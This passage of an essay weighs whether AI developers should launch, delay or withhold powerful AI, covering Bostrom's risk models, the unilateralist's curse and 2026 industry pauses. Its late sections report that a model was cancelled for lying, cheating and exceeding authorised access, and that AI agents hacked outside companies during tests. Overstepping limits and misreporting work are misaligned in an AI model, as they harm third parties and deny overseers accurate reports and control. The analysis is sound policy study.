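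Bostrom cites no survey for this guess, but he has some evidence that people value extra life even in old age. In a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But people who are reluctant to give up time they already have may not be willing to risk it to gain more.

Another critic argued that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a planner and ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the risks can help her. One can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should choose. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the two cases still differ greatly, because a heart patient accepts the risk of surgery for herself, while those who launch a superintelligence impose its risks on everyone.

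People's interests also differ more than an average shows. Suppose again that the risk falls by 10% a year. Someone who expects to live five more years does best if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 65%, while someone who expects to live another 70 years does best if it comes when the risk has fallen to about 11%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

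A majority vote would not remove the conflict. If the majority chose an early launch, young people who voted against it would still face a risk they had refused, and if it chose delay, dying people would lose their only chance of a cure. Someone who thinks imposing a risk is worse than withholding help will find the young people's complaint more serious, while someone who judges acts and omissions alike has to compare what each group could lose.

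Bostrom's model also treats a given chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing that share of people for certain. He says in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand for the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill. One critic concluded that the first model would justify killing 97% of people to give the remaining 3% very long lives. The critic thought this plainly horrible, but pointed out that humanity could recover from it, unlike extinction.

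Bostrom answered that his first model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The critic replied that the problem also arises in Bostrom's later models, with smaller percentages. The dispute resembles the one about the ambulance that improves every resident's prospects by sometimes running people over. If running them over is wrong even though everyone gains in expectation, a higher average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

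### Whether delay does harm

The calculations give equal weight to deaths from a failed launch and deaths from ageing. Someone who accepts the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing would say that deaths from a failed launch are harm done, while deaths from ageing are only harm allowed. If the years lost in a failed launch count double, the highest risk of failure at which launching now is better than never launching falls only from 97.1% to 94.4%, because the possible gain of 1,360 years is so much larger than the 40 years at stake. If harm done counts a hundred times as much as harm allowed, that threshold is about 25%. Harm done would have to count more than 300 times as much to rule out launching at a 10% risk.

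So a moderate version of the doctrine barely changes Bostrom's result. Opponents of launching have a stronger case if they count future generations, insist on consent or dispute the 1,400 years. A strict right not to be killed could also rule out a launch, but its supporters would have to say how small a risk of violating it is permissible, as with the skiers.

A developer that pauses before it has launched anything seems only to allow the deaths of people who die of old age during the pause, because they are no worse off than if it had never started work. The surgery comparison may suggest that delay does harm too, but a surgeon who opens a patient's chest and then walks away leaves her worse off than if he had never begun, so he can't say that he merely let her die.

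The comparison with the surgeon fits better if earlier development has created new dangers. Bostrom warns that a pause could leave people exposed for longer to the risks of existing AI systems without the help of better ones. If hardware keeps improving during the pause, progress could also be more sudden and dangerous once the pause ends. A developer that helped create such dangers would have a duty to deal with them, and stopping work might not be enough to meet it. But the developer might be able to meet it by building better defences against existing systems instead of launching superintelligence.

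Who imposes the delay also matters. By McMahan's test, a company that withholds its own system allows people to die, much like a company that stops making its own treatment. A government that forbids a willing company to launch is closer to the committee that bans a treatment, and may do harm if the system would have been safe. The government could reply that it is protecting people from a risk they never accepted. Bostrom worries that a temporary ban could become permanent. The government would then need to justify losing every later chance to launch safely, as well as the years of delay.

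## Releasing or withholding AI when rivals can act too

Bostrom's calculations treat humanity as one patient making one decision. In practice, several companies and governments may each be able to launch a powerful AI system, and none of them controls the others. A dangerous system may therefore reach the public because one developer out of five misjudged it, and a developer that withholds its system may see a rival release a similar one a month later.

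### When one misjudgement is enough

Suppose five developers can each release the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases it. If each of *N* developers errs with probability *p*, the chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even among people who care only about the common good and are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The most optimistic person decides what happens, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia, expecting them to do little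 harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but his decision alone was enough to start a plague of them.

The 41% figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent. Developers who run similar tests and read the same research will probably make some of the same mistakes. If their errors always coincided, the chance of a wrongful release would be only 10%. But a developer that stands to make money from a release may be more likely to judge it safe. If each had an independent 20% chance of error, the chance of a wrongful release would be 67%.

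The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a decision, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. Suppose all five developers must agree before anyone releases a system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous. The chance that at least one blocks a safe system is then 41%.

If a release has the same possible results as the committee's treatment, +100 or −60, the average regret depends heavily on who decides:

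| Who decides | Average regret if the system is harmful | Average regret if the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 6 | 10 |
| Any of five can release | 24.6 | Less than 0.01 |
| Any of five can block | Less than 0.01 | 41 |
| A majority of five | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The unilateralist's curse gives developers a reason to hold back when any one of them can release a system. But it doesn't always favour caution, because when any one of them can stop a release, it gives them a reason to be slower to object.

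### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for developers to share their evidence before anyone acts. This may resolve the disagreement, but people often still disagree after seeing the same facts, and some evidence is dangerous to share.

A developer can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone. If it is about to release a system that four others could have released, it should ask why they haven't. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a developer's estimate of a release's value should be before it acts, in a simple case where the true value and each developer's error both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A lone developer should release whenever its estimate is above zero. If two developers could act, each should release only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1.

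People seldom have estimates precise enough for this, so the third remedy is to let the group decide, even when they privately disagree. Letting one arbitrarily chosen developer decide for everyone would bring the chance of a wrongful release back down to 10%. A majority vote would lower it to about 0.9%, because at least three of the five developers would have to make the same mistake. If a vote is impossible, a developer can estimate how it would turn out and act on that.

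In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists did something similar. They agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing.

It is harder to say who should vote. If two of three developers favour a release but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it, a vote among the developers seems unfair. It may also be skewed, because companies that thought the technology too dangerous to build would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems but don't settle them.

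Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that progress has often come from people who defied everyone else. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that deferring to the group does most harm where people are already too reluctant to act alone. AI developers can earn a great deal by releasing a system first, so they are unlikely to be too reluctant to release one.

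### If a rival will release anyway

Developers often argue that holding back achieves nothing if a rival will go ahead. Suppose a rival will release the same system with probability *r*, whatever this developer does, and that a second release makes no further difference to the public. If the system is safe with probability *p*, releasing it has an expected value of 160*p* − 60 and withholding it has an expected value of *r* × (160*p* − 60). The advantage of releasing is therefore

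(1 − *r*) × (160*p* − 60).

If a rival is 90% likely to release the system, this developer's decision matters only a tenth as much, but releasing still beats withholding only if *p* is above 0.375. If the rival is certain to release the same system at the same time, both options have the same result and neither carries any formal regret. The developer then has no reason to prefer either option for the public's sake, and its only remaining consideration is its own gain.

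The argument justifies a release only if the developer differs from its rival in some way. One common claim is that the technology would otherwise be in worse hands. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic makes the same argument about countries in its scenarios for 2028, saying that democracies must lead in developing AI. But a safer system protects people from a more dangerous one only if it replaces the dangerous system or helps people defend against it. If both systems are in use, people face the risks of both.

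A rival that is certain to go ahead may still do so later. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's view that a few months often separate the leading American companies, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A leading developer that holds back can therefore give the public some extra time, though usually no more than the length of its lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work, but no American company could secure that much time alone.

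A developer's decision may also influence its rivals' decisions. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a race to the top, in which one company adopts a safety practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. If so, the example helps only if it advances safety more than it speeds up the race to superintelligence.

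A hired killer can't excuse himself by saying that someone else would have taken the job. People who accept the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing can say something similar about an AI developer, and argue that it has more reason to withhold a system if a rival is certain to release the same one. Suppose again that doing harm counts twice as much as allowing it. The public gets the same benefits whoever releases the system, but the developer does the harm only if it releases the system itself. It should therefore withhold the system if there is any chance of harm, because the public loses nothing.

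Critics who judge acts and omissions alike will say that withholding an AI system when a rival would release a similar one anyway spares the developer from causing harm directly but helps no one. They can still condemn most real uses of the rival as an excuse for release, since developers are rarely certain what a rival will do and usually profit from assuming that it will release.

### Pausing if others pause

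In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This makes some sense, because a company with no lead gains little time by stopping. But if every company followed the same policy, none would stop when the race was closest, which is when they are most tempted to skimp on safety.

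A developer can instead promise to pause if its rivals do. Suppose two developers both think a system has a 30% chance of being safe, so releasing it has an expected value of −12 for the public. Each cares about the public's expected loss, but also values the sales it would make at 5. The table shows how one developer would value each combination of choices.

| | Rival withholds | Rival releases |
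|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | −12 |
| Release | −7 | −7 |

A developer that expects its rival to release will also release, since −7 is better than −12. If it expects its rival to withhold, it will withhold. Both developers would prefer that neither release, but each needs to know that the other will withhold. If they can verify this, a promise to withhold if the other does is enough. But if they valued their sales at 20, releasing would be worth 8 to each whatever the other did, and neither would have a reason to keep its promise. Stopping them would then take a law or some other outside penalty.

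Fudan University describes a report that makes a similar case for a conditional pause. According to the report, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. The report therefore proposes that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, subject to effective verification.

Amodei's three proposals from September also differ in whose cooperation they need. Anthropic committed by itself to the first, which gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's to check whether a company keeps its promises. The second needs cooperation from other companies and democratic governments, and the third needs it from rival governments. By November he was also calling for binding law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that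 doesn't comply could endanger the public, which is the unilateralist's curse applied to safety standards.

He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first is about rivals. Thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, his objection is to pausing alone, and better ways to verify that others had paused could resolve it. If he wouldn't, his case depends on the benefits and the level of risk, and he would have to defend it even if Anthropic had no competitors.

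### What developers did in 2026

Companies' decisions in 2026 were rarely a simple choice between releasing an AI system and withholding it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but restricted what it would do. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report, explains that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the level of cyber ability the company calls Critical. OpenAI gave it first to a limited number of organisations and planned to offer it to paying subscribers next. The model refuses advanced requests, such as writing working code to exploit a software flaw, though OpenAI planned to relax this for vetted security specialists. The company was trying to avoid releasing too much or withholding too much, so it kept the most dangerous abilities from most users but planned to let defenders use them.

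Later that month OpenAI abandoned the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways but didn't meet the company's standard for staying within its authorised limits or for telling users what it had done. These faults matter more in a model that works unsupervised, because a user who isn't watching relies on the model's account of what it did.

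Other leaders disagreed about whether companies needed to slow down together. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's September essay, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported that month. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported.

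Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can hold back without an agreement, but not that every company will. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that it said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

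On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposed legally requiring other companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in this way.

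The delay was only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which would make up for some of the lost time, and that it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. Anthropic gave up some of its lead, but a six-week delay is too short to show whether it would give up all of it.

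The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI said it would rather never build a superintelligence than build one in a way that made humanity lose control of its future. It also argued for shared safety standards so that cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage, as Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) explains.

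Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. A leading company could gain from rules that kept others from catching up, but this motive doesn't show that the rules are bad. A delay that only Anthropic observes also helps its competitors.

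### Which mistake gets noticed

When an AI system does harm, investigators can often trace the harm back to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI said its AI was responsible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. In September, after inquiries from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies in May.

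These cases also show that tracing harm takes effort and sometimes fails. The research group Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website, but could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. More capable systems might hide their actions better, which could make the harm from a release harder to see too.

Standart reports that an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, played the main part in the Hugging Face breach. A developer that keeps a model from the public may therefore still expose other people to it through testing and internal use. Unlike delaying a launch, delaying training, as Anthropic did, addresses this risk.

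The benefits lost by withholding a model are much harder to trace than the harms caused by releasing it, so a developer that wants to avoid public blame has a reason to withhold too much, as drug regulators do.

Inside a company, the harm from caution can be easier to see than the benefit. Managers can see a missed launch date and a rival's growing sales, but not a disaster they prevented. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar problem in how developers evaluate AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing records or making payments. Developers usually measure how many tasks an agent completes and how quickly, so an agent that stops to check something looks worse even if it was right to stop. An agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets full marks. The paper cites Kapoor and colleagues, who found that some tests of web agents give a score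 of zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

Researchers have built tests for how often models refuse harmless requests, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say there is no systematic way to measure how often agents act without good enough grounds. They propose that an agent should pause only for a specific reason, such as missing information or authorisation, and record what was missing and what happened next. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, their method blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and left 75–92% of authorised tasks usable. A company could use the records to check whether each pause was justified, instead of counting every pause as a failure.

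Companies could keep similar records when they withhold whole models, stating which test a model failed and what they expected it to be good for. But we couldn't learn from those records what would have happened if a model had been released. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, it might have deceived many users and damaged their systems, or its faults might have been a minor nuisance compared with the work it did.

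Rivals can provide some of the missing evidence. If another company releases a similar model and it causes little harm, OpenAI has a reason to think its standard was too strict, much as a committee that withheld a treatment can learn from a country that approved it. The comparison is imperfect, because the other model may not have the faults that worried OpenAI. This evidence also requires somebody to take the risk, so if every developer agreed to hold back, none of them would learn this way whether they had been too cautious.
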